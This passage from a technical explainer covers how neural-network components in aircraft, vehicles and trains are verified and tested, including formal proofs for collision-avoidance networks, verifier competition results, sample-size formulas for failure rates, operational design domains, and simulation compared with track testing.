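Both proofs succeeded. The VerticalCAS networks gave the same advice as the original table only 94.9% of the time, and a simple comparison would not have shown whether the differences were safe. The proof shows that they cannot cause a near collision as long as its assumptions hold. Julian and Kochenderfer also relaxed several of those assumptions.

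| System | Assumption | Result of relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | The pilot accelerates exactly as expected | Still safe with deviations of up to 5 ft/s²; no proof at 6 ft/s² |
| VerticalCAS | The pilot responds at once | No proof with a delay of up to 3 seconds, until an added rule limited reversals of advice |
| HorizontalCAS | The other aircraft flies straight | No proof for slight turns, until retraining made the networks give warnings more often |
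| HorizontalCAS | The sensors measure position exactly | No proof with errors of up to 5% |

VerticalCAS also relies on the other aircraft flying level, and the team kept this assumption. HorizontalCAS relies on both aircraft flying at fixed speeds, with the other aircraft slower than one's own. When the two speeds were equal, the method could not prove safety.

The margins can be small. With deviations of 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed vertical gap when horizontal separation is lost was 101 feet, one foot more than the limit.

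Reachability methods also show how a pilot's delay can make good advice fail. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft slightly below another. The system advises the pilot to descend, but the pilot has not yet reacted and is still climbing. Once the aircraft is above the other, the system advises a climb, just as the pilot starts to follow the earlier advice to descend.

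A proof can fail even when the system is safe, because the method treats any advice possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, and so may include near collisions that could never happen. A successful proof depends on its assumptions, several of which concern uncontrolled inputs, such as the pilot's reaction time and the other aircraft's path.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a box, a property and a time limit. The time limit averaged about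 2 minutes 20 seconds in the main track.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. The table shows the winner's results on six of the sets.

| Problem set | Inputs | Network parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved or wrong |
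|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 12,000 | 1.7 million | 14 | 45 | 1 |

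ACAS Xu is now an easy case for verification tools. In 2017, proving the first property took an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks where a proof was found. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the previously unsolved one about strong turns. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network, which has 138 million parameters, but some of that network's properties allow only one pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks. The overall figure of 94% also does not predict how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own network, because the competitors propose many of the problems themselves and often remove the easiest ones.

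Most of the image problems concern robustness: the answer should stay the same when every pixel changes slightly. Other properties include whether a controller keeps a small drone stable and whether an output moves in the right direction when an input rises. For the drone, the researchers model its motion with a second network and verify the two networks as one, an approach that *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also describes. The proof then relies on the second network matching the real drone's motion.

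Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but lowers its accuracy. One network in the competition, trained this way to classify small photographs, was right on 84% of the ordinary test images. When every pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, α,β-CROWN could prove it right on only 66%. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. *Complete* verifiers, which always reach an answer if they have enough time, are the slowest. A comparison cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found no tool for aircraft collision avoidance that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

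Verifiers are programs and can give wrong answers. In the main track, the winner gave one and another tool, ACT, gave ten. ACT also reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers, a type of image network, whereas α,β-CROWN reported them for 123. ACT received full marks under the rules because no other tool found a counterexample. However, the problems' proposers had already removed the images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to expose. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that other software can check.

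Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Verifiers often model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds numbers, so an output that barely satisfies a property in the proof may violate it on the aircraft. Engineers therefore need to verify the network as the aircraft's computer will run it, or prove the property with a margin larger than the rounding error.

### A trial on aircraft bearings

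EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried such proofs on an industrial component in their 2023 study ForMuLA, where they also proposed dividing an ODD into subspaces. The component is a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, and maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, proofs and supporting statistics provided evidence about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA and Collins concluded that the tools can help meet several of EASA's objectives, but need further development before they can handle larger networks.

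Collins Aerospace also supplied three networks for this kind of task to the competition, where they appear in the table above as "life of aircraft parts". Their properties come in three types:

- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 inputs change by between 5% and 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when the inputs shift by between 5% and 20%.
- "If-then" rules: the estimate stays within an expected range when the inputs lie within given ranges.

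Seven tools solved all 62 problems. But the proofs for the first two types of problem cover only small regions around individual points from the test data, not the space between those regions. For robustness, at most 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs vary. Only the "if-then" rules resemble the ranges in an ODD.

EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists the three test cases that MLEAP, a follow-up project, chose: ACAS Xu for drones, speech recognition for air traffic control, and maintenance inspection by camera. Only ACAS Xu has a small set of physical inputs whose ranges engineers can write down directly.

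### Why rain does not fit in a box

If a network receives voltage or altitude as a number, the listed range directly bounds the network's input. A network that processes camera images receives pixel brightness values, and no range of those values corresponds to "rain up to 7.6 millimetres an hour".

Suppose rain changes the brightness of some pixels by 40 levels out of 255. An engineer might try a box in which every pixel can change by up to 40 levels. If the original image shows a pedestrian in a coat of brightness 100 on a road of brightness 180, the box also contains an image in which the coat is 40 levels brighter and the road 40 levels darker. Both then have a brightness of 140, and the pedestrian disappears. No detector could pass, even though rain would not produce this counterexample. A box of 2 levels avoids this problem but is too small to include the changes that rain causes.

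Text causes a similar difficulty. In one of the competition's problem sets, researchers converted rewordings of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing them as the range of inputs. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a point in such a box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

It is hard to bound the images that even a slight camera movement can produce. In the MetaRoom problems, researchers used a detailed 3D scan of indoor scenes to calculate each pixel's lowest and highest values as the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees to either side. A supplier would need 8,000 such rotation ranges to cover the 2 degrees in each direction that the driver-monitoring camera's bracket allows, for one axis in one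 scene.

### Proofs through a model of the image

Researchers can bound the factors that determine an image, such as the position of an aircraft, instead of bounding its pixels. An image model G turns a few numbers z that describe these factors into an image, which the network f takes as input. The verifier treats f(G(z)) as a single network and checks every z in a box Z.

One problem set in the competition uses this method for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The image model has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The property requires the steering command to stay close to that of a simpler linear controller. The winner proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted the other.

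The first two inputs have units that could appear in an ODD, but the other two do not. The model learned those two from images, and nobody can tell which of their values correspond to "wet" or "low sun". A proof for the range from −0.8 to 0.8 therefore cannot be translated directly into a claim about weather.

The proof covers only images that the model can produce. If D is the set of real images that meet the listed conditions, the most it can establish about them is:

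P(failure | x in D) ≤ P(G cannot produce x from its true z in Z | x in D)

Even if the model could reproduce 97% of the real images exactly, each from the correct position, the network could still fail on all the other 3%. The proof would therefore limit the failure rate only to 3%, far above the rates that safety analyses usually allow. Real cameras also add noise, so an exact match is very unlikely. A model with four inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, so the proof, taken literally, may cover hardly any image that a camera will record.

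Engineers can narrow this gap by proving the property for every image within a few brightness levels of a generated one. They can then search for the closest image the model can produce to each real recorded image and count how often the difference exceeds the tolerance, which makes part of the question statistical. A larger tolerance covers more real images but makes the proof harder, and eventually the problem of the vanishing pedestrian returns. The same doubt about realism applies to simulators.

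An image model can also have errors that the proof cannot reveal. In another problem set, a generator draws a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The property requires the two distances to agree. Because the researchers trained the networks together, both might have learned to associate 20 metres with a car that is too large. The distances would then agree and the proof would succeed, but the estimate would be wrong for a real car.

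Counterexamples are less sensitive to such errors. An engineer can look at the generated image, discard it if it is unrealistic, and otherwise try to recreate the situation with a real camera. An image model can therefore help find faults even when it is too inaccurate to support a proof that there are none.

For the runway camera, engineers could build G from geometry, with distance, descent angle and visibility as inputs. Each input has a unit and a range in the ODD, and engineers can check the predicted runway outline against recorded images. The model would still omit tyre marks, puddles and half-melted snow unless someone thought to add them.

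## Statistical testing and how many samples it takes

Engineers can prove little about a network that processes camera images, so for most such components they test a sample of inputs and estimate how often the component fails. Pai explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for ordinary software, and instead set stricter development requirements where a failure would do more harm. The aim is to find and correct the programmers' errors.

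Engineers cannot fix a trained network's mistake by correcting a faulty line of code. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) mentions a network that labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Nobody knows which of the network's many parameters to change to correct that mistake. One failed test is therefore not enough reason to reject the network, and Wiesbrock thinks users may be well satisfied with one error in 10,000. Testers have to measure the failure rate, which depends on the inputs they choose.

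### How the mix of conditions changes the score

Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its maker promises a customer in Germany 90% accuracy, and the customer hires two testers, who use 1,000 pictures each. The first chooses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The second chooses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so on the real mix the classifier scores

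4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%

and its maker has kept the promise, although the second tester would have rejected it.

The second tester could correct the result without new pictures by applying the German weights to the separate scores for cats and dogs. But only 100 of the pictures show cats, and those now carry more than half the weight. The corrected score is about as precise as one from 465 pictures chosen at random.

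### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from real use, and each has the same unknown probability p of causing a failure. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n, an expression that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also start from. To claim that the failure rate is below p, the tester wants a component with a rate of p to pass only rarely, say with a probability α of 5%:

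(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per test is below p = 10^-3, a tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure (2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, rounded up). For small p, the required number of tests n is roughly 3/p.

The rule often rejects good components. One that fails half as often as the target allows still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in those 2,995 tests. A fairer test is longer and allows some failures. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for its length, where p₀ is the target and p₁ is the better rate that the component probably has:

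n ≥ (z₁√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z₀√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The values z₁ and z₀ come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the tester will accept each kind of mistake. In the last column below, p₁ is half the target rate. A component with rate p₁ fails the test 20% of the time (z₁ = 0.84), and one exactly at the target rate passes 5% of the time (z₀ = 1.64).

| Target failure rate | Tests if no failure is allowed | Tests if some failures are allowed |
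|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 | about 2,000 |
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | about 20,100 |
| 10^-4 | 29,956 | about 200,700 |

For the middle row, the component passes with up to 12 failures. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives a similar rule for a claimed failure rate of 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point. The rule requires 9,326 tests and allows at most 513 failures. A component with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time, so a safety engineer would probably want a stricter limit.

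### What a narrower ODD gains

The size of the ODD does not appear in these formulas. A random sample of 2,995 encounters supports a claim of 10^-3 whether the ODD is one bus route or all the roads in Europe, just as an opinion poll needs about as many people in a small country as in a large one.

Such a claim covers only the average failure rate. The driver-monitoring camera could meet it and still fail every time in a combination of conditions that makes up one use in 10,000. A separate claim of 10^-3 for each of the camera's 540 combinations would take 540 × 2,995 = 1,617,300 tests without a failure. The supplier would then no longer need to know how common each combination is, because a camera that fails at most once in a thousand uses in every combination also meets that limit in any mixture of them. The same evidence would apply in a sunny country and a dark one. But hardly any camera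 would pass, since even one that failed only once in 10,000 tests would fail at least once in about 140 of the 540 combinations.

Narrowing the ODD therefore does not reduce the number of tests needed for an overall claim, but it can remove the conditions that cause failures. The pedestrian detector that misses one person in a hundred on wet nights has an overall miss rate of 10^-3 in the city where wet nights supply 10% of the encounters. It would have only a 5% chance of passing 2,995 random tests there without a miss. If its developers exclude wet nights, it must still pass 2,995 tests, but it always does, because it misses no one in other conditions.

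A narrower ODD also needs fewer separate claims. The 135 combinations in which the camera has to estimate gaze would take about 404,000 tests. A small domain is easier to sample fairly too, because a team can observe how often it rains on one shuttle route much more easily than across a continent.

### Attaching probabilities to the ODD

Wiesbrock proposes a "probabilistically extended ontology" as the basis for a fair sample. The ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD and their properties, and it sorts every situation into exactly one class. The extension gives each class a probability. If 3/7 of the animals in German pictures are dogs and a third of those dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 1/7.

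An ODD for automatic trains has too many classes for anyone to fill in by hand. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller only for the frequency of each separate condition and for rough rules about how conditions depend on one another. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps those frequencies and follows the rules as closely as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it snows in 5% of hours and freezes in 20%, and that the modeller adds the rule that snow falls only when it is freezing. The joint distribution then has snow and freezing together in 5% of hours, freezing without snow in 15%, and neither in 80%.

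| Condition | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing, snow | 1% | 5% |
| Freezing, no snow | 19% | 15% |
| Above freezing, snow | 4% | 0% |
| Above freezing, no snow | 76% | 80% |

Without the rule, four out of five snow tests would take place above freezing.

Other rules are looser. Temperature follows a curve over the day, and a "noise" setting controls how far it may deviate from that curve. In the railway model, a route has three to seven sections, which tend to be longer and straighter on high-speed lines than on urban lines. The program first samples an abstract test, such as a route whose first section is short and curves left. It then picks an exact length and radius within the ranges and adds signals, road crossings and cars so that a simulator can show the scene.

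The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the classes. In principle, each class should be split until the component is equally likely to fail in every situation within it. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, and recommends making the model as fine as a team can manage.

There is still little evidence for the method. Wiesbrock and Großmann tried it on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, whose developers reported about 95.5% accuracy. Test sets that included all combinations equally often gave scores clearly different from that figure. Sets that matched the frequency of each attribute came closer, and sets that also modelled the dependencies came closer still, although the team estimated these dependencies from web statistics and its own experience. All the test pictures came from the training data, so the experiment could show which method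 best reproduces the developers' figure, but not whether that figure holds on a real street. The railway model also leaves out some dependencies, such as drivers slowing down near a crossing, and a thorough trial on a concrete AI system has yet to be done.

### From a system's safety target to a network's error rate

In Pai's example of the taxiing aircraft, the safety analysis allows the component to miss a "No Entry" sign in 2 × 10^-4 of taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the component reports a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability m, independently of the others, then

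P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For m = 0.1, the result is 5 × 10^-5, a quarter of what the analysis allows. It reaches the limit at m = 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most one image in ten, although the component may miss only one sign in 5,000.

But images taken within about a second of each other are not independent. Suppose one sign in a hundred is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images, and the network misses 9.1% of the images of clean signs. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but the component misses at least one sign in a hundred, 50 times as many as the analysis allows. Pai acknowledges the correlation and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. Testers therefore have to count missed signs as well as missed images.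 With the failure-free rule, that requires 14,978 separate approaches to a sign.

Pai also works out how many images it takes to measure the miss rate itself. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability δ that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than ε:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 10^-3, which gives 26,393 images. The inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, so it is pessimistic. A normal approximation gives about 6,800. Both figures assume independent images, and frames from a few long videos of the same signs would not be independent.

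### Very small failure rates

Some failure-rate targets are so low that no practical number of tests can confirm them. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, find such targets reasonable because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a rate of 10^-9 an hour means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

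Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later repair achieves less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose mean time to failure grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew almost 12-fold. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only more failure-free running can show that it has not. This is a greater worry for neural networks, because retraining can change every parameter.

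Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and run quickly in tests. If an input arrives once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. A network can also process years' worth of stored images quickly, but testers still need that many independent images and the correct answer for each. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this measurement, and engineers who only follow the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

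Another approach is to combine several weak detectors. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, want driverless freight trains to miss fewer than 10^-7 obstacles an hour. Each module in their design contains a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, and in their example each of these misses 4% of obstacles. If the two fail independently, both miss the same obstacle 0.04² = 0.16% of the time. The train brakes unless three such modules all report a clear track. With two obstacles a day, it misses

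2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10^-10 obstacles an hour

This result depends on all six detectors failing independently. If one obstacle in 10,000 fools all of them, perhaps because it is the same colour as the track bed, the rate rises to about 8 × 10^-6 an hour, over 80 times the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing independence by comparing which pixels each detector relied on, but two detectors can rely on different pixels and still miss the same obstacle. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, and this example supports their argument. Meeting the limit requires that fewer than one obstacle in 830,000 fool all six detectors, and showing that directly would take about 2.5 million tests without a failure.

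### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile and n is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Fleets have since become much larger, and Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025. With no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was below 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human figure. One death would raise the distance needed to show a rate no higher than the human figure from 275 to 435 million miles.

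For more common crashes, such a fleet already provides plenty of data. If people driving the same roads have a certain kind of crash once per million miles, a fleet that has 50 in 100 million miles is clearly doing better. But a fleet's total usually combines several software versions and cities. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another, so miles driven in dry Phoenix are weak evidence of how well the software drives in snow.

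### Sampling rare events

Testers can save many tests by choosing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If situation x occurs with probability Pr(x) in real use and the tester picks it with probability q(x), each failure counts with the weight Pr(x)/q(x):

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × [Pr(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

In the city where wet nights make up 2% of encounters, the pedestrian detector fails once in 5,000 random encounters, so observing 100 failures takes about 500,000 encounters. Testing only on wet nights reduces this to 10,000, with each failure weighted by 0.02. Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations, which made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

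The method works only if the testers know where failures can occur, because the estimate leaves out any failures where q(x) is zero. The wet-night tests, for example, give the total miss rate only if the detector never fails at other times. A miss rate of 10^-4 at those times would raise the total from 2 to about 3 in 10,000, and ruling out that rate would take another 29,956 tests without a failure.

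### Covering every combination or sampling by frequency

Wiesbrock considers combinatorial test results invalid for learned components unless the testers also know how often each combination occurs. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a network that finds objects in photographs, using test sets that covered all pairs, triples or quadruples of properties. The stricter the coverage, the less the test set resembled the training data, and the scores did not match the developers' figures.

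This is a strong objection to using such a test set to estimate a failure rate. The 20-test plan for the driver-monitoring camera is unrepresentative, so its pass rate is a poor estimate of the pass rate in ordinary driving. But combinatorial testing is meant to find faults, and random sampling is bad at finding rare ones. A combination that occurs once in 100,000 encounters has only a 3% chance of appearing in 2,995 random tests. Even if the camera's 540 combinations were all equally common, covering each at least once would take about 3,700 random tests on average. Gleirscher and colleagues use this kind of calculation, the "coupon collector's problem", to decide how long to sample before concluding that their classes of obstacle are complete.

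How much a rare combination matters also depends on the harm it can do, which a plain failure rate doesn't measure. The National Academies call for datasets divided into scenarios, each with a severity, and for risk (harm multiplied by probability) to stay within a set tolerance over a range of possible scenario frequencies.

Wiesbrock also accepts that an overall rate can be unfair. Suppose a train's detector misses people with light skin at a rate of 10^-10 and people with dark skin at 2 × 10^-8. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 10^-8, which might be the target, but the risk for people with dark skin is 200 times as high. Wiesbrock therefore wants a separate claim for each group, tested with the mix of other conditions that occurs within that group. Showing a rate of 10^-8 would take about 300 million tests without a failure for each group.

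A team can combine the two approaches by testing every combination, recording the results separately and weighting them by frequency. Weighting works only if each combination has been tested. The tester with too many dog pictures could correct the score only because some of the pictures showed cats. This approach fits EASA's request for test data that are both complete and representative.

The team then has to decide where to spend its remaining tests. Under a standard rule called Neyman allocation, the number of tests for combination i is proportional to

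φᵢ × √(μᵢ(1 − μᵢ))

where φᵢ is the combination's share of real use and μᵢ is its failure rate, estimated from a first round of tests. Of two equally common combinations, one that fails 1% of the time gets about ten times as many tests as one that fails 0.01% of the time. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend this rule but print it without the square root, which would make the ratio about a hundred to one.

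## Simulation compared with tests in the physical world

A team that has decided which combinations of conditions to test also has to decide where to test them. A physical test of whether a shuttle stops for a child who runs out from behind a van requires a closed road, a child-sized dummy on a moving platform and perhaps twenty minutes for each run. A simulator can run the same encounter in seconds, in any weather, and nobody gets hurt if the shuttle fails to stop. But the result depends on how accurately the simulator models the van, the child and the brakes.

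### From software to the public road

Teams usually test in several steps and replace more of the simulation with physical equipment at each one.

| Step | What is physical | What the tester can set | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Nothing | Every condition in the model | Anything the model omits |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer, sometimes the sensors | The same, plus voltage and temperature | Real roads and real light |
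| Vehicle in the loop | The vehicle, on rollers or an empty track | Simulated traffic and obstacles | How the sensors respond to real obstacles |
| Closed track | Vehicle, sensors, road and dummies | Layout, speeds, paths of the dummies | Sun, wind and most weather |
| Public road | Everything | Route, hour, the vehicle's own speed | Other people and the weather |

The step determines which of the listed conditions a test can cover. For the driver-monitoring camera, a programmable power supply lowered the voltage to 8 volts. Pure software simulation could not test this condition unless somebody had modelled the power supply, because simulated code otherwise keeps running at any voltage. Simulation is better suited to testing a low sun, because software can set the sun at any angle immediately, while a track crew has to wait for it and may get cloud instead.

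Aviation testing has similar steps: desktop simulation, tests with a flight computer on a bench, taxi tests and flights. Flying two crewed aircraft within 100 feet of each other to test a collision-avoidance system would be too dangerous, so testers can fly one real aircraft against a simulated intruder.

### From an ODD to a scenario that a tester can run

An ODD lists conditions but no events. It may allow rain, parked vehicles and pedestrians without including the event of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Testers add the events and commonly write each scenario at three levels of detail. For the invented hospital shuttle, the levels might look like this.

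| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstract | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the shuttle approaches |
| Logical | Shuttle speed 10 to 40 km/h; rainfall 0 to 7.6 mm/h; light 1 to 2,000 lux; pedestrian 5 to 40 m ahead, walking at 0.5 to 3 m/s |
| Concrete | 24 km/h; 4 mm/h; 30 lux; 12 m ahead; 1.4 m/s |

Testers can run only concrete scenarios, in which every parameter has a specific value. The shuttle's ODD gives the ranges for speed, rain and light, and limits the shuttle to 25 km/h in moderate rain. It doesn't give ranges for how fast people walk or how close to the shuttle they step out. The testers have to find those ranges elsewhere, for example in accident records, and a range that is too narrow excludes dangerous encounters from the tests even though the ODD stays the same.

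With ten values for each of the five parameters, this one logical scenario produces 100,000 concrete ones, before the rain rule removes some. One computer would need 35 days to simulate them at 30 seconds each, while a track crew working day and night would need almost four years at 20 minutes each.

### Searching for failures

Most of those 100,000 runs would be uneventful, so testers often let a program search for the dangerous ones. The program needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure. If d(t) is the distance between the shuttle and the pedestrian at time t, and the shuttle should always stay at least 2 metres away, one suitable score is

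ρ = minimum over t of (d(t) − 2)

A run in which the shuttle stops 5 metres short scores 3, and one in which it passes within 1.5 metres scores −0.5. Any negative score is a failure. A fall from 3 to 0.4 gives the program a reason to try more scenarios like the last one, which it wouldn't have if both runs were recorded only as passes. Evolutionary search keeps the lowest-scoring scenarios, then changes and recombines them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses its predictions to pick the next scenario.

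A search for failures cannot show that none remain. Because it favors dangerous scenarios, testers can estimate a failure rate from its results only if they correct for that selection, as in rare-event sampling.

The search also finds mistakes in the simulator. If the simulated brakes respond too slowly on one steep street, scores there will be low, so the program will concentrate on that street and return many failures that no real shuttle would have. Checking the findings on a track therefore becomes more important as the search becomes more intensive.

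### The hazard boundary of a component

A search of this kind usually varies the surroundings and leaves the learned component unchanged. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) also varies the component's behaviour. Its method, MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), searches for the boundary between component behaviour that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate and behaviour that leads to a hazard.

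The position of that line depends on the scenario. Suppose someone is standing in the road 30 metres ahead of the shuttle, and the detector misses them at first. At 40 km/h on a dry road, braking at 5 m/s², the shuttle needs 12.3 metres to stop. It covers the other 17.7 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the detector must report the person within that time. At 25 km/h on a wet road, braking at only 3 m/s², the limit is 3.2 seconds. A two-second delay would cause a collision in the first scenario and be harmless in the second. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a car mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian and stops for it, making an error but causing no hazard.

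With traffic, bends and several kinds of error, no such formula exists, and testers have to run the whole vehicle in simulation. Sharifi lists three difficulties with this: the number of combinations is enormous, each simulation takes a lot of computation, and testers cannot control every variable even in a simulator. For example, pedestrians in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, may take random paths, so the same scenario with the same component behaviour can end safely in one run and in a collision in the next.

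MLCSHE deals with the first two difficulties by splitting the search into two populations, one of scenarios and one of component behaviours. It scores each member of one population by running it with members of the other, keeps the promising ones in each, and repeats. Each half of the search then has far fewer parameters to vary. For the third difficulty, the method estimates how likely a safety violation is around each combination of scenario and behaviour, and looks for the boundary zone where outcomes change from mostly safe to mostly unsafe. On a simulated self-driving car, it was significantly more effective and efficient than a standard genetic algorithm or random search. Sharifi counted the distinct boundary points each method found, so that a method could not score well by finding the same point many times.

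A designer can use the boundary to determine how long a detector may go without reporting anything, and a run-time monitor could use it too. But the boundary is specific to the simulated vehicle. If the real shuttle's brakes were 10% weaker than the simulated ones, the limit on the dry road would fall from 1.6 to just under 1.5 seconds. A detector that reported nothing for 1.5 seconds would then pass in simulation, but the real shuttle would hit someone.

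### What a paired experiment measures

Testers can find such differences directly with a paired experiment, in which they run the same concrete scenarios in simulation and in the physical world and compare the outcomes. The most important results are the share of simulated failures that also occur physically and the share of simulated passes that also pass physically. The second matters more for a safety claim because most simulated runs are passes.

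Both shares depend on the set of scenarios as well as on the simulator. The table shows results on two sets of 10,000 scenarios for a hypothetical simulator that catches 80% of physically unsafe scenarios and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe ones.

| | 10 physically unsafe | 1,000 physically unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in both | 8 | 800 |
| Unsafe only in simulation | 10 | 9 |
| Unsafe only physically | 2 | 200 |
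| Simulated failures that recur | 44% | 99% |
| Simulated passes that hold | 99.98% | 97.8% |

The simulator looks unreliable at finding failures in the first set and excellent in the second, even though only the scenarios changed. Published shares are therefore hard to compare unless the testers explain how they chose which scenarios to run.

### The first experiments with cars

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first such experiments with a full-size car, in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They described a pedestrian crossing in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random parameters, and searched for failures in simulation with a toolkit called VerifAI. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The team selected some simulated runs that had ended safely and some that had not, and repeated them with a dummy pedestrian at a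 test site in California.

Of the track runs based on unsafe simulations, 62.5% were also unsafe, and one ended in a collision. Of those based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe. The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 of 8 runs and 14 of 15, for which the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%. The team found possible causes of failure in the car's perception, prediction and planning software. The car and pedestrian followed similar but measurably different paths in simulation and on the track, and even repeated simulations of the same test varied a little.

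The experiment supports using simulation to choose track tests, since a few hours on the track produced several unsafe runs. It gives much less support for replacing track tests with simulated passes. If one in 15 simulated passes were unsafe on the track, 10,000 passes would include about 670 unsafe scenarios. Under the failure-free rule, showing with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of simulated passes are also safe on the track would require 2,995 physical runs without a mismatch. Showing a failure rate of at most 10^-3 without a simulator takes the same number of runs.

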